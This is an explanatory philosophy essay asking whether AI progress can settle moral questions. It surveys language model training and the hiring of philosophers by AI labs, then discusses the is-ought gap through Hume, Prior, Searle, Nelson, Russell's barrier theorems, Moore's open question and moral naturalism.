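# Can progress on AI settle questions about what should be?

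## What is being asked, and why do people hope AI will answer it?

Philosophers have long argued about whether people have free will, what knowledge is and what makes an action wrong. Some now hope that work on artificial intelligence (AI) will answer these questions, including the moral ones. How reasonable this hope is depends on the kind of question. For example, whether an AI system can feel pain is a different kind of question from whether people should protect it if it can.

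Whether a system feels pain is a factual question. Nobody can answer it with certainty, but researchers know roughly what is relevant. Only a conscious system could feel pain, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an emerging consensus that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are unlikely to be conscious. One reason is that the models lack features that leading theories of consciousness require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states. Some philosophers go further and hold that consciousness depends on a living metabolism, so no silicon chip could have it. These disputes are about what the system is like, and research on brains and machines can make progress on them.

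Suppose researchers settled the matter and the answer was yes. People could accept every fact about the system and still disagree about what they owe it. One person might think that pain counts the same wherever it occurs, another that human control over powerful machines comes first. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, raised both concerns in Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today’s Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026). He said that companies must not repeat past "moral errors", but also must not grant rights so early that people can no longer control and regulate the systems. It is unclear what further measurement would show people how to weigh these concerns against each other. Millière and Buckner similarly say that many regard conscious AI as technologically feasible, but add in a note that this does not make it desirable.

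### Sorting the questions

A *descriptive* claim, such as "most people keep their promises", is about how things are, were or will be. A *normative* claim, such as "people ought to keep their promises", is about what people should do, believe or value. Some normative claims are not about morality, such as "nobody should believe that on such thin evidence".

Claims also differ in how people come to know them. People know an *empirical* claim by observation or experiment, and an *a priori* claim by reasoning alone, as in mathematics. This distinction is separate from the one between descriptive and normative claims, since some descriptive claims are a priori, such as the claim that there is no largest prime number. How people know normative claims, if they do, is disputed in *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how anyone could know them. "Is lying wrong?"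 is a question in ethics, while "If lying is wrong, what makes it so, and how would anyone find out?" is a question in metaethics. Moral realists, for instance, hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

Philosophical questions fall into three groups. Some are about what is, such as how the mind relates to the brain, how words come to refer to things, and whether the will is free. Others are about what should be, such as whether lying is ever right, whose welfare counts, and how much evidence a belief requires. The rest are mixed and need answers of both kinds. The philosophy of AI also includes both kinds of question. Müller's *Philosophy of AI* divides the field into what AI is, what AI can do and what AI should be, and only the last is normative.

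Practical questions usually have both descriptive and ethical parts. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, gives the example of a laboratory that must decide how much authority to give an AI research system that helped design the tests used to assess it. How much a pass is worth depends on how the tests came about, but deciding what a pass permits also takes arguments about risk, responsibility and justified delegation, which need ethical premises. Separating the two parts is useful because progress on the descriptive part can easily be mistaken for progress on the whole question, as when a laboratory learns that its tests were sound and assumes this settles how much risk it may take.

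### How a language model is trained

Most of the present hope rests on large language models. Millière and Buckner describe how companies make them. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Developers feed it text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this across text from websites, books and computer code that often totals trillions of words. This stage, *pretraining*, produces a model that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, the developers train it further on sample prompts with suitable responses, and then on responses that people have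 ranked, so that it comes to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. In a further stage, the most advanced models learn to write out intermediate steps, a *reasoning trace*, before they answer.

A system trained to predict text may be able to do more than predict text. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to infer otherwise from the training task alone. They are just as wary of treating a tidy reasoning trace as proof of reasoning, because in some experiments the logical validity of the trace had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. On moral questions, human judgments of good and bad enter a model at least twice, through the moral talk in the training text and through the rankings. When a model answers that pointless pain is bad, the obvious first explanation is therefore that people put the answer there.

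### Evidence or philosopher

People who expect AI to help with philosophy may have either of two hopes. The first, *AI as evidence*, is that what researchers find by building AI will answer philosophical questions. This hope is as old as the field. The 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which made the term "artificial intelligence" popular, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. On that view, a running program tests a theory of the mind. Müller still maintains that "if we want to understand ourselves, we have to understand AI".

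Grammar is an example of AI serving as evidence in an old debate. In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that being grammatical is different from being statistically likely, and for decades linguists assumed that no learner could get the rules of a language from the statistics of its sentences. Language models made it possible to test this. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", a model that merely matched the verb to the nearest noun would continue with "is". Capable models rate "are" as more likely. Researchers have also trained models only on text in which subject and verb are side by side, and those models still made the verb agree when many words came between. These results count against the claim that no learner could get syntax from data even in principle. They are much weaker evidence against the narrower argument that children must have innate constraints to learn grammar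 as they do, because language models take in orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. Millière and Buckner call language models "thought experiments brought to life", but conclude that they extend the old debates, and sometimes complicate them, without settling them. Grammar is also an entirely descriptive matter, so it is the kind of subject where evidence from AI should be most useful.

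*AI as philosopher* is the hope that AI systems will reason their way to the answers themselves. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) describes part of this work. A philosopher proposes a theory, for example that the right action is the one that maximises net pleasure, and then checks what it implies in particular cases, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Where theory and intuition clash, the philosopher revises one or the other until principles and judgments fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, thinks that sufficiently advanced systems will probably acquire this ability by default. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it in the way people would endorse on reflection.

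Under the first hope, people study the AI system as evidence and draw the philosophical conclusion themselves, whereas under the other, the system draws the conclusion and people have to decide what to make of it. Either could succeed without the other. A small model that could not argue about anything may still be excellent evidence about grammar, and the way a brilliant artificial philosopher was built might reveal nothing about human minds.

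### Why the hope is strong in late 2026

AI's results in mathematics have done the most to raise expectations. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on open mathematical problems, as Weinberg (2026) reported in *Those OpenAI Math Results* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Mathematicians work a priori, and philosophers mostly do too, so the results raise the question of whether philosophy is next. Weinberg thinks that some philosophical problems are solvable, at least in principle, and that some future form of AI will quite likely be able to solve them. His examples are whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, and which theory of one thing best fits a theory of another. He thinks most "solutions" that human philosophers offer are similarly conditional, taking the form "if this, then that", and he expects AI to be good at conditionals. Such an answer helps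 only people who accept the "if".

Other philosophers are already working on getting AI to do philosophy. Clay and a colleague have a prototype, Pensatura, meant to deliver "philosophy on demand". Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, predicts that AI systems will drive a significant portion of philosophical research, though he grants that there is not yet a well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem. Goodsell and Thornley (2026), in *AI Philosophy Competition*, invited essays written mainly by AI for a committee of philosophers, including David Chalmers, to judge, with results due at the end of January.

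AI companies are also hiring philosophers. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021, shapes the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models, and Carlsmith joined her there last year. At Google DeepMind, Iason Gabriel leads the work on AI and morality, and the laboratory recently hired Henry Shevlin from Cambridge to work on machine consciousness, among other things. *Від безробітних до затребуваних*, in the Ukrainian magazine Фокус, reports that the New York Times found at least six philosophers at each of the two companies. Their work at DeepMind ranges from the ethics of self-driving vehicles to workshops in "moral imagination" for engineers. At Anthropic, Askell led work on the latest version of Claude's "constitution", a 78-page document of rules and principles for the model, which the company published in January. Hindustan Times' *Why big AI labs are hiring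 so many philosophers* quotes Luciano Floridi of Yale, who calls the departures from philosophy departments a "haemorrhaging".

Some people doubt the firms' motives for hiring philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports the charge of "ethics-washing" alongside a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that his company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed the rules for ChatGPT. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, has since left, and Humphreys (2026), in *Why you should quit the coding job and retrain as a philosopher for hire*, noted that the company had not refilled the post by August. OpenAI said that ethical considerations were "deeply embedded" in its work. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, was more positive, telling Observer that the firms hire people who really do probe the issues. Even if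 he is right, the jobs are evidence of demand for answers to normative questions, not evidence that AI can supply them, because the laboratories currently pay people to do that work.

### What it would take to settle a question

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that it is possible in principle to build AI that will "discover the right answers to important moral questions". The figure is a personal judgment with no timeline. It rests on three considerations: philosophy needs little contact with the physical world, so progress could be quick; humans acquired some philosophical insight even though evolution never selected them for it; and a world full of advanced AI would have a great deal of intellectual labour available for finding better methods.

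The philosopher Daniel Kaufman, one of the doubters, cites philosophy's record. In Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026), he writes that after millennia of credible disagreement the great disputes are "never going to lead us to a 'pile of truths'". One reader replied that the record looks so poor only because a question leaves philosophy once somebody answers it. Whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning were both once philosophical questions. This is a good reply for descriptive questions, but those examples are all descriptive. For a normative example, the reader offered the rejection of slavery. The response was that such a consensus can flip quickly, and that those who lose it can only hang "wrong" signs around people's necks.

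Here the two sides have started to use different standards, because "settle" can mean establishing an answer as correct, bringing informed people to agree on it, or deciding what will happen. In many past societies educated people agreed that slavery was acceptable, but few would now say that their agreement established that it was. A decision can be made without proof or agreement. IBM offers models with dials that let a business customer choose, for example, how far to favour individual agency over social harmony. The customer's choice decides how the system will behave, but nobody has shown the setting to be right, and the next customer may prefer the opposite. Bentham's Bulldog's figure of sixty per cent concerns correctness, whereas Kaufman is mostly predicting that philosophers will never agree. Both could be right, since a machine might find the true moral theory and fail to convince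 philosophers. A laboratory that writes a constitution for its model decides what the model will do without waiting for the true theory to be found or for philosophers to agree.

Philosophers usually trace the *is–ought gap* to David Hume in the eighteenth century. It is the objection that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. On this view, AI research cannot by itself establish what anyone ought to do, because all its findings are descriptive, including the finding that a system gave a particular moral answer.

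## Can an "ought" be validly derived from an "is"?

The is–ought gap goes back to one paragraph of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), in book 3, part 1, section 1. Hume wrote that in every system of morality he had come across, the author starts with ordinary reasoning about what is or is not the case, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs. Then, suddenly, every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume called this change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning that a great deal depends on it. Since "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", he wanted authors to explain it and to give a reason for what seemed to him "altogether inconceivable", that this new relation could be deduced from others that are "entirely different from it".

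Readers disagree about how much Hume was claiming. Taken literally, the passage is a demand for an explanation. Hume writes only that the deduction "seems" inconceivable, which leaves open the possibility that someone could show how to do it. On the better-known reading, he meant that no normative conclusion follows from descriptive premises. Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, defends this reading by pointing to the preceding argument, where Hume 
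argues that reason does not discover moral distinctions. Reason could prove a moral claim only if the claim were self-evident or followed from something self-evident, and by this point Hume believes he has shown that no moral claim of any substance is self-evident. On Pigden's account, Hume uses the paragraph on "is" and "ought" to rule out the remaining possibility, that morality could be deduced from self-evident truths of another kind. Pigden adds that Colin Drummond, who taught Hume logic at Edinburgh, told his students that a valid conclusion contains no new matter, only the terms of the premises rearranged.

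Later in the same book, Hume argues from how people feel about broken promises to the conclusion that people ought to keep their promises. This is awkward for the logical reading, though whether he contradicted himself depends on what counts as a deduction.

### Validity and bridge premises

An inference is *logically valid* if its form alone guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. Logicians define this with *models*. A model specifies what things there are and what they are like, in enough detail to make every sentence of a language true or false. A conclusion follows logically from some premises if it is true in every model where all the premises are true. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" fails this test, as Pigden points out, because "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers" has the same form. Anyone who knows what "bachelor" means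 can still see that Fritz has no wife. The inference becomes logically valid if we add the premise "no bachelor has a wife", which is true by definition.

Moral arguments often need such an addition too. "This experiment causes needless pain" does not by itself imply that the experiment is wrong, but it does when combined with "whatever causes needless pain is wrong". A premise that links facts to a normative conclusion is a *bridge premise*. Here the bridge premise is itself normative, so the argument does not challenge Hume's view. It would if the bridge premise only stated what a word means, as the one about bachelors does.

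Pigden therefore separates two theses. *Logical autonomy* is the claim that nobody can derive a moral conclusion from non-moral premises by logic alone. *Semantic autonomy* is the stronger claim that nobody can do it even with the help of definitions. He thinks Hume held only the weaker thesis, since Hume's argument about promises relied on a definition of virtue.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended a form of Hume's thesis in 1949. In 1960 he published a set of counterexamples to it that use nothing but elementary logic. Pigden (2025), in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*, boils them down to a pair of arguments. One of them adds an alternative to a fact:

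- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- Therefore, either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is valid, because an "either/or" sentence is true if at least one of its halves is. The companion argument begins with the "either/or" sentence and eliminates one half:

- Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
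- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid. If the "either/or" sentence is normative, then the argument that ends with it goes from a descriptive premise about tea to a normative conclusion. If the sentence is descriptive, then the argument that begins with it goes from only descriptive premises to a conclusion about whom people ought to shoot. Either way, one of the arguments validly derives an "ought" from an "is", so Hume's thesis is false in its simple form. Critics cannot blame a hidden bridge premise, because both arguments are valid without one.

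Still, Prior's argument does not seem to give us a way to learn what people ought to do from facts about tea. Someone who accepts the "either/or" sentence only because tea-drinking is common will give it up on hearing that tea-drinking is rare, rather than conclude that anyone ought to be shot. This is why most later writers have tried to repair the thesis.

One repair is to classify mixed sentences as neither normative nor descriptive and apply Hume's thesis only to pure ones. Gillian Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, explains why this restricts the thesis too much. The mixed sentence "Either tea-drinking is common or all New Zealanders ought to be shot" is equivalent to "if tea-drinking is not common, all New Zealanders ought to be shot", which is a fairly typical bridge premise. A version of Hume's thesis that does not cover such sentences leaves open whether people can derive their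 bridge premises from facts.

Toomas Karmo suggested in 1988 that derivations of this kind may be valid but are never *sound* (a sound argument is a valid one with true premises). In the real England, the "either/or" sentence is true because people drink tea, whatever they ought to do, so Karmo counts it as non-ethical. In an imaginary England without tea, it is true only if people ought to shoot New Zealanders, so he counts it as ethical. In either England, the argument with true premises does not go from non-ethical premises to an ethical conclusion. Maitzen, in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, rejects this way of classifying sentences and aims to show that sound derivations exist.

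### Searle's promise

John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to derive an "ought" that nobody could dismiss as a logician's trick. His example goes roughly as follows:

1. Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones promised Smith the money.
3. So Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. So Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

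Searle admits that these steps need additional premises. Saying the words amounts to promising only under certain conditions. For example, Jones must be awake and serious, he must speak English, and he must not be acting in a play. But these are ordinary facts that anyone could check. Searle thinks it is true by definition that a promise creates an obligation, because this is what distinguishes a promise from a statement of intention. The last two steps hold only "other things being equal", since Smith may release Jones from the debt, or Jones may have a more pressing duty. With that qualification, Searle regards them as tautologies too.

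James and Judith Thomson objected to the proviso that other things are equal. It means that nothing cancels or outweighs Jones's duty to pay, which looks like a moral judgment. Searle replied that if nobody can in fact give a reason against paying, the proviso holds and no evaluation is necessary. If critics still insist that it is evaluative, he can move it into the conclusion, which becomes "other things being equal, Jones ought to pay". Pigden thinks Searle's argument fails but agrees with him on this point, because a conditional duty is still a duty. For example, "You ought to obey the sovereign's commands" means that if the sovereign commands something, you ought to do it, and people have disputed that claim fiercely.

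Other critics said that the argument depends on a moral principle, that people ought to keep their promises. Searle replied that this principle is true by definition, like the statement that triangles have three sides. People can reasonably ask, from outside the institution of promising, whether to have it at all. Within the institution, anyone who recognises something as a promise already grants that, other things being equal, the speaker ought to keep it.

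But a person can describe an institution without joining it. Antony Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, compares "promise" with words such as "infidel" and "kulak", the Soviet label for supposedly rich peasants. A historian can establish that a man met all the factual conditions for being a "kulak" without agreeing that he deserved what followed. Similarly, one could say that Jones did what people who accept the institution call promising. On Flew's account, the norm is introduced when a speaker uses "promise" without this reservation and so accepts the institution. Searle had anticipated a similar objection. He granted that an anthropologist could restate every step as a report of what English speakers call a promise, but thought this irrelevant because his own argument used the words literally. If Flew is right, though, using them literally is how the speaker commits to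 the norm.

Pigden argues that if a principle is true by definition, nobody who understands the words can deny it. William Godwin, the radical philosopher, denied in 1793 that promises create obligations. He argued that if an act is right, one ought to do it whether or not one has promised to, and if it is wrong, no promise makes it right. Godwin's view is eccentric, but he plainly understood what a promise was, so by Pigden's test it is not true by definition that promises create obligations.

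The duel was between the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, and the Earl of Winchelsea, who had publicly accused him of plotting to bring in Catholicism. When Winchelsea refused to apologise, Wellington challenged him. Someone could argue step by step, as Searle does, from the words of the challenge to the conclusion that Winchelsea ought to fight or apologise. Anyone who understood duelling would agree that its rules required this, yet many people at the time thought duelling was barbaric. So the facts establish what Winchelsea ought to do *according to the rules of duelling*, and likewise what Jones ought to do *according to the rules of promising*. A chess player in check "ought" to get out of check in the same sense. To reach a moral conclusion about Jones, Searle needs to add a normative bridge premise, that people morally ought to do what the rules of promising require.

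Searle also replied to this kind of parallel, saying that obligations are by their nature things people accept, so the challenge placed Winchelsea under no obligation, whereas Jones had bound himself. Pigden answers with Hume's observation that subjects from Persia to Holland believed they were born owing obedience to their rulers. They may have been wrong, but they did not misunderstand the word "obligation", so consent is not part of its meaning.

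The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models is a set of rules. We can work out from its text what a model ought to do according to those rules. To conclude that the model actually ought to do it, we need the further premise that the rules are good ones to follow.

Hume himself tried to supply the premise that Searle's argument lacks. He defined a virtue as any quality that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation". People who consider the matter from a general point of view approve of keeping promises and are displeased when promises are broken. Given the definition, it follows that keeping promises is a virtue and that people ought to do it. If the definition were correct, this argument would derive an "ought" from facts about human psychology, and semantic autonomy would be false. Pigden thinks the definition is incorrect, because one can say without contradiction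 that a well-informed, impartial spectator approves of something that is not a virtue. In the twentieth century, G. E. Moore turned this kind of doubt into a general argument against defining "good" in factual terms.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Mark Nelson published a counterexample in 1995 that involves no institutions and no "either/or" sentences. It borrows its characters from the comic novels of P. G. Wodehouse:

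- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.
- Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
- Therefore, Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this argument among several hundred philosophical and political positions, together with objections that raters scored from 0 to 1. One objection is that the premise about what Aunt Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, although the AI model Claude Opus 4 evaluated it favourably. The raters were right, because the premise describes what she believes, and it could be true even if she were mistaken or if nothing were right or wrong.

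The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to an objection to the other premise. The premise that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true covers her beliefs about what people ought to do. It therefore implies the normative claim that whenever she believes people ought to do something, they ought to do it.

A defender can answer that the premise only attributes truth to a set of beliefs and uses no moral word. Someone could accept it without knowing whether Aunt Dahlia has any moral beliefs. In a remark that Maitzen quotes, Nelson notes that few people would expect a purely logical barrier between the psychological and the humorous, and asks why they expect one between the descriptive and the moral. In *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (2007), Nelson takes up the usual answer, which is that logic is conservative and a conclusion never contains more than the premises do.

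How to classify the premise matters less than how anyone could know it is true. Suppose that Aunt Dahlia's beliefs about horses and train times all turn out to be true. This is evidence that she is right about Bertie only if her reliability extends to morality, which nobody can check the way they can check a train time. Replacing her with an AI system gives the argument that people would need in order to learn from a machine what they ought to do. The premise that the machine's moral answers are true would be just as hard to check.

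### Repairing the thesis

Prior refuted the simple thesis, but several philosophers have proved versions that his examples do not disprove. The inference from "tea-drinking is common in England" to the "either/or" sentence shows how these versions differ.

Pigden's version, from 1989, depends on which terms in the conclusion one can replace. If one changes "ought to be shot" to "are hedgehogs", the inference is still valid, and its conclusion becomes that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden proved that whenever a non-logical term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, one can replace it with any other term of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. He calls such a term "vacuous". In Prior's companion argument, the "ought" appears in the "either/or" premise as well as the conclusion. If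 one replaces it in the premise with hedgehogs, the conclusion that people ought to shoot New Zealanders no longer follows. So the companion argument has a normative premise, and neither argument gets a non-vacuous "ought" from an "is".

Pigden's proof works only if "ought" is not a logical word in the way that "not" and "all" are. Many logicians think it is one, and study *deontic logic*, which has rules for "ought" and "permitted". One rule is that whatever is obligatory is permitted. If this were a law of logic, it would follow from any premise, including one about tea, and "permitted" would not be idle in it, because replacing it with "forbidden" would make the inference invalid. Pigden therefore has to deny that such rules belong to logic proper.

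Gerhard Schurz found a version for people who accept deontic logic. He keeps the "ought" and replaces what comes after it. If "tea-drinking is common" entails that either it is common or people ought to shoot all New Zealanders, it equally entails that either it is common or people ought to praise and pamper them. As Pigden explains, Schurz's proof shows that facts alone never yield an "ought" that favors one action over another. The proof assumes that the logic contains no bridge principles connecting what is with what ought to be. It also needs a list of normative expressions fixed beforehand. Russell sees this as a weakness, because the two sides often disagree about which expressions are normative.

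Russell's own version needs no list. In standard deontic logic, something ought to be the case if it is the case in every *ideal world*, a possible world in which things are as they should be. Russell holds the facts fixed and changes which worlds count as ideal. "Tea-drinking is common in England" stays true whichever worlds count as ideal. But "All New Zealanders ought to be shot", even if it starts out true, becomes false once a world with living New Zealanders counts as ideal. She calls a sentence normative if some change of ideal worlds can turn it from true to false, and descriptive otherwise. The same definition applies to a set of premises taken together.

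With these definitions, she proves that a normative conclusion does not follow from descriptive premises *unless* it is true under every choice of ideal worlds in every model in which the premises are true. In the proof, she supposes that this exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true and some change of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. Since the premises are descriptive, they are still true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

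The "either/or" sentence is normative under this test, because where tea-drinking is rare its truth depends on which worlds are ideal. But the inference to it falls under the exception, because in every model in which tea-drinking is common, it remains common whatever is ideal, so the "either/or" sentence remains true too. Prior's companion argument is no counterexample either, because its premises are not jointly descriptive. If tea-drinking is rare, the "either/or" premise can be true only if people ought to shoot New Zealanders, and a change of ideal worlds can make that false. The Aunt Dahlia argument also has a normative premise, that everything she believes is true. If her belief about Bertie stays the same but he stays single in the ideal worlds, that belief becomes false, and so does the premise. The raters' preferred objection picked out the same premise.

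The exception is there mainly because of an argument that George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If so, it follows from "Jones cannot pay" that it is not the case that Jones ought to pay. The premise looks descriptive and the conclusion normative, and this time the conclusion matters in practice, because it means that Jones has no obligation to pay. Pigden can reply that "ought" does not imply "can" as a matter of logic, so the argument needs "ought implies can" as an additional premise. Russell prefers to accept the inference and limit the thesis. If Jones pays in no possible world, then he pays in no ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal. People believe in the gap because they think the norms could differ while the facts stay the same, but if Jones cannot pay, no difference in the norms could make it true that he ought to.

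The exception does only limited damage. Facts can cancel a duty to do the impossible, but they can't settle which of two possible things Jones ought to do, because whichever one is proposed, we can let the ideal worlds be those in which he does the other.

### Other barriers of the same kind

In *Barriers to Consequence*, Greg Restall and Gillian Russell (2010) noticed that Prior's argument also works against theses that hardly anyone doubts. One is that no conclusion about the future follows from premises about the past. But "Moore belonged to the Apostles", a Cambridge society, entails that either he belonged to it or a climate catastrophe will kill billions. If this conclusion is about the future, the thesis is false. If it is not, then this conclusion and the premise that Moore did *not* belong together entail the catastrophe, though neither is about the future. Their first repair left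 mixed "either/or" sentences unclassified and did not cover arguments like Mavrodes's, which combine "ought" with "can".

Russell's later theorem deals with both problems and applies to five barriers. For each barrier, some change can make the conclusion false while the premises stay true.

| Premises | Conclusion | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| About particular things | About everything | More things are added |
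| About the past or present | About the future | A different possible future comes about |
| How things are | How things must be | More possibilities are added |
| Without words like "I" or "here" | With such words | Someone else speaks, or speaks elsewhere |
| Descriptive | Normative | Different worlds are ideal |

Two of the Cambridge spies, Burgess and Maclean, fled to Russia, but it does not follow that all of them did. The general claim becomes false once we include Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there. The other barriers also have exceptions like the one for "ought". For instance, if something must always be the case, it follows that it will be the case.

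Hume's thesis is highly controversial, whereas the abstract of Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment* describes the other barriers as close to platitudes. Treating them alike gives people who accept the others a reason to accept Hume's too, but it also changes what they can conclude from it. Some philosophers have taken the gap as support for *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgments express attitudes and are not true or false in the way that factual claims are. Nobody argues like this about the future. We cannot deduce tomorrow's weather from today's, but there will still be a fact about it. Pigden concludes that the gap gives non-cognitivism no support. He thinks general features of logic explain the gap more simply than non-cognitivism does, since they also prevent people from deriving conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that do not mention hedgehogs.

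Some critics think that logic is the wrong place to look. Woods and Maguire, in *Model Theory, Hume's Dictum, and the Priority of Ethical Theory*, complain that definitions based on models, including Restall and Russell's, interfere with substantive debates about the nature of the ethical. The test based on ideal worlds, for example, lets any possible world count as ideal while all the facts stay the same. Someone who thinks that wrongness simply *is* a natural property, such as causing needless suffering, will say that many of these combinations are impossible. Pigden answers a closely related objection by saying that even if the facts do necessitate the moral truths, the link between them is not a truth of logic. This protects the theorem, but it also shows how little the theorem rules out. Maguire argues in *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* that what matters to metaethics is a different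 thesis, that non-ethical facts alone never fully ground (roughly, account for) ethical ones. Someone could accept every proof about deduction and still reject this thesis.

So nobody can deduce from purely descriptive premises that people ought to do one of two possible things rather than the other. Anyone who reaches such a conclusion has either used a normative premise or reasoned non-deductively. People often reason non-deductively about the future. Past sunrises don't entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet people know that it will. This doesn't show that people can know moral claims in a similar way, or that any moral claims are true, but the limit on deduction doesn't rule out such knowledge.

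## Could facts settle what should be without a logical derivation?

Scientists rarely deduce their theories from their data. Geologists believe that an asteroid hit the Earth about 66 million years ago partly because a thin layer of clay from that time contains a lot of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust and more common in asteroids. The clay is evidence of an impact, though it does not entail one, because so much iridium is much more likely to be there if an asteroid struck than if none did. If moral claims can have evidence of this kind, it matters much less that nobody can deduce them from facts.

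Facts can be evidence for a moral claim when someone already has a view about what matters. Suppose a woman is 80 per cent confident that it is wrong to hurt animals for sport and sees nothing else wrong with angling. She thinks it 50 per cent likely that fish feel pain, so she is 40 per cent confident that angling for sport is wrong. If new research makes her 90 per cent sure that fish feel pain, that 40 per cent rises to 72 per cent. The research has given her a reason to change her mind about angling, though she has not deduced that it is wrong. She is still 80 per cent confident that it is wrong to hurt animals for sport, because the research did not bear on that belief.

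To test that figure by observation, she would need something people are more likely to observe if hurting animals is wrong than if it is not, and it is hard to say what that would be. Some philosophers answer that wrongness is part of the natural world and has effects like anything else. On their view, facts *constitute* moral truths, meaning that being wrong is the same thing as having some natural property. Others think facts only *explain* moral truths. Angling may be wrong because it hurts the fish, although being wrong and hurting fish are different things. In that case, people still need some way to know that hurting is the kind of thing that makes an act wrong.

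### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness is not the same thing as any natural property. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means "pleasant".
2. Then to ask whether something pleasant is good is just to ask whether something pleasant is pleasant.
3. But people who understand both words can seriously ask whether a pleasure is good, for example a torturer's pleasure in his work. Nobody can seriously ask whether a pleasure is pleasant.
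4. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
5. The same goes for any other definition that anyone proposes.

Moore tried this on a more sophisticated definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. One can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something. Moore says that someone who asks this is not thinking of anything as complicated as whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it.

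Shackel (2021) describes Moore's whole argument as an argument by exhaustion. Either "good" stands for something complex, which a definition could break into parts, or it means nothing, or it stands for something simple. Moore uses the open questions to rule out the first possibility, and he rules out the second because everyone understands the question "Is this good?" He concludes that goodness is simple, like yellow. Physicists can identify the light vibrations that make people see yellow, but the vibrations are not what people mean by "yellow". Similarly, Moore accepts that all good things might turn out to share some other property, such as being pleasant, but he calls it the "naturalistic fallacy" to mistake that discovery for a definition of goodness.

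He also pointed out that defining "good" makes it impossible to argue about what is good. If one person defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired", the second can prove at most that pleasure is not what people desire, which is a claim about psychology. Or they may be arguing about how most people use the word, but that gives nobody a reason to act. A developer who built one of these definitions into a machine would have the same problem. The machine might identify pleasant outcomes perfectly, but its users could still ask whether they ought to pursue them.

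William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumes what he needs to prove. Someone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. A correct definition may also be hard to recognise, so a question can seem open to people who know the word well but have never analysed it.

### The discovery that water is H2O

A more damaging objection is that Moore infers a claim about things from a claim about words. In 1700 people knew what "water" meant, but nobody knew that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Even if they had fully understood an explanation of hydrogen and oxygen, they could still have asked whether water consists of them. By Moore's test this question was open, yet the answer was yes. Sturgeon (2006), in *Ethical naturalism*, says Moore wrongly assumed that two terms can refer to the same property only if they are synonymous.

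Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, open in principle to scientific methods. *Analytic* naturalists think that moral claims mean the same as certain very complex scientific claims, and they are the ones Moore's argument threatens. *Synthetic* naturalists think the two differ in meaning but are about the same facts, as with water and H2O. Synthetic naturalism developed mostly from the 1980s onwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), naturalism is now perhaps the most popular view in metaethics.

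If goodness is like water, researchers might be able to discover what it is. But chemists started with samples that everyone agreed were water, whereas people disagree about which things are good. Richard Boyd, a leading synthetic naturalist, therefore looked at what causes people to use the word "good". On a *causal theory of reference*, "water" refers to H2O because H2O caused people to use the word as they do, whatever they believed about it. Boyd proposed in 1988 that "good" similarly refers to the property that regulates how people use the word, in a way that tends to make their beliefs about that property more accurate over time. He suggested that people once disagreed about slavery and the divine right of kings because of distorting influences such as self-interest, and that their moral views converged as these influences weakened.

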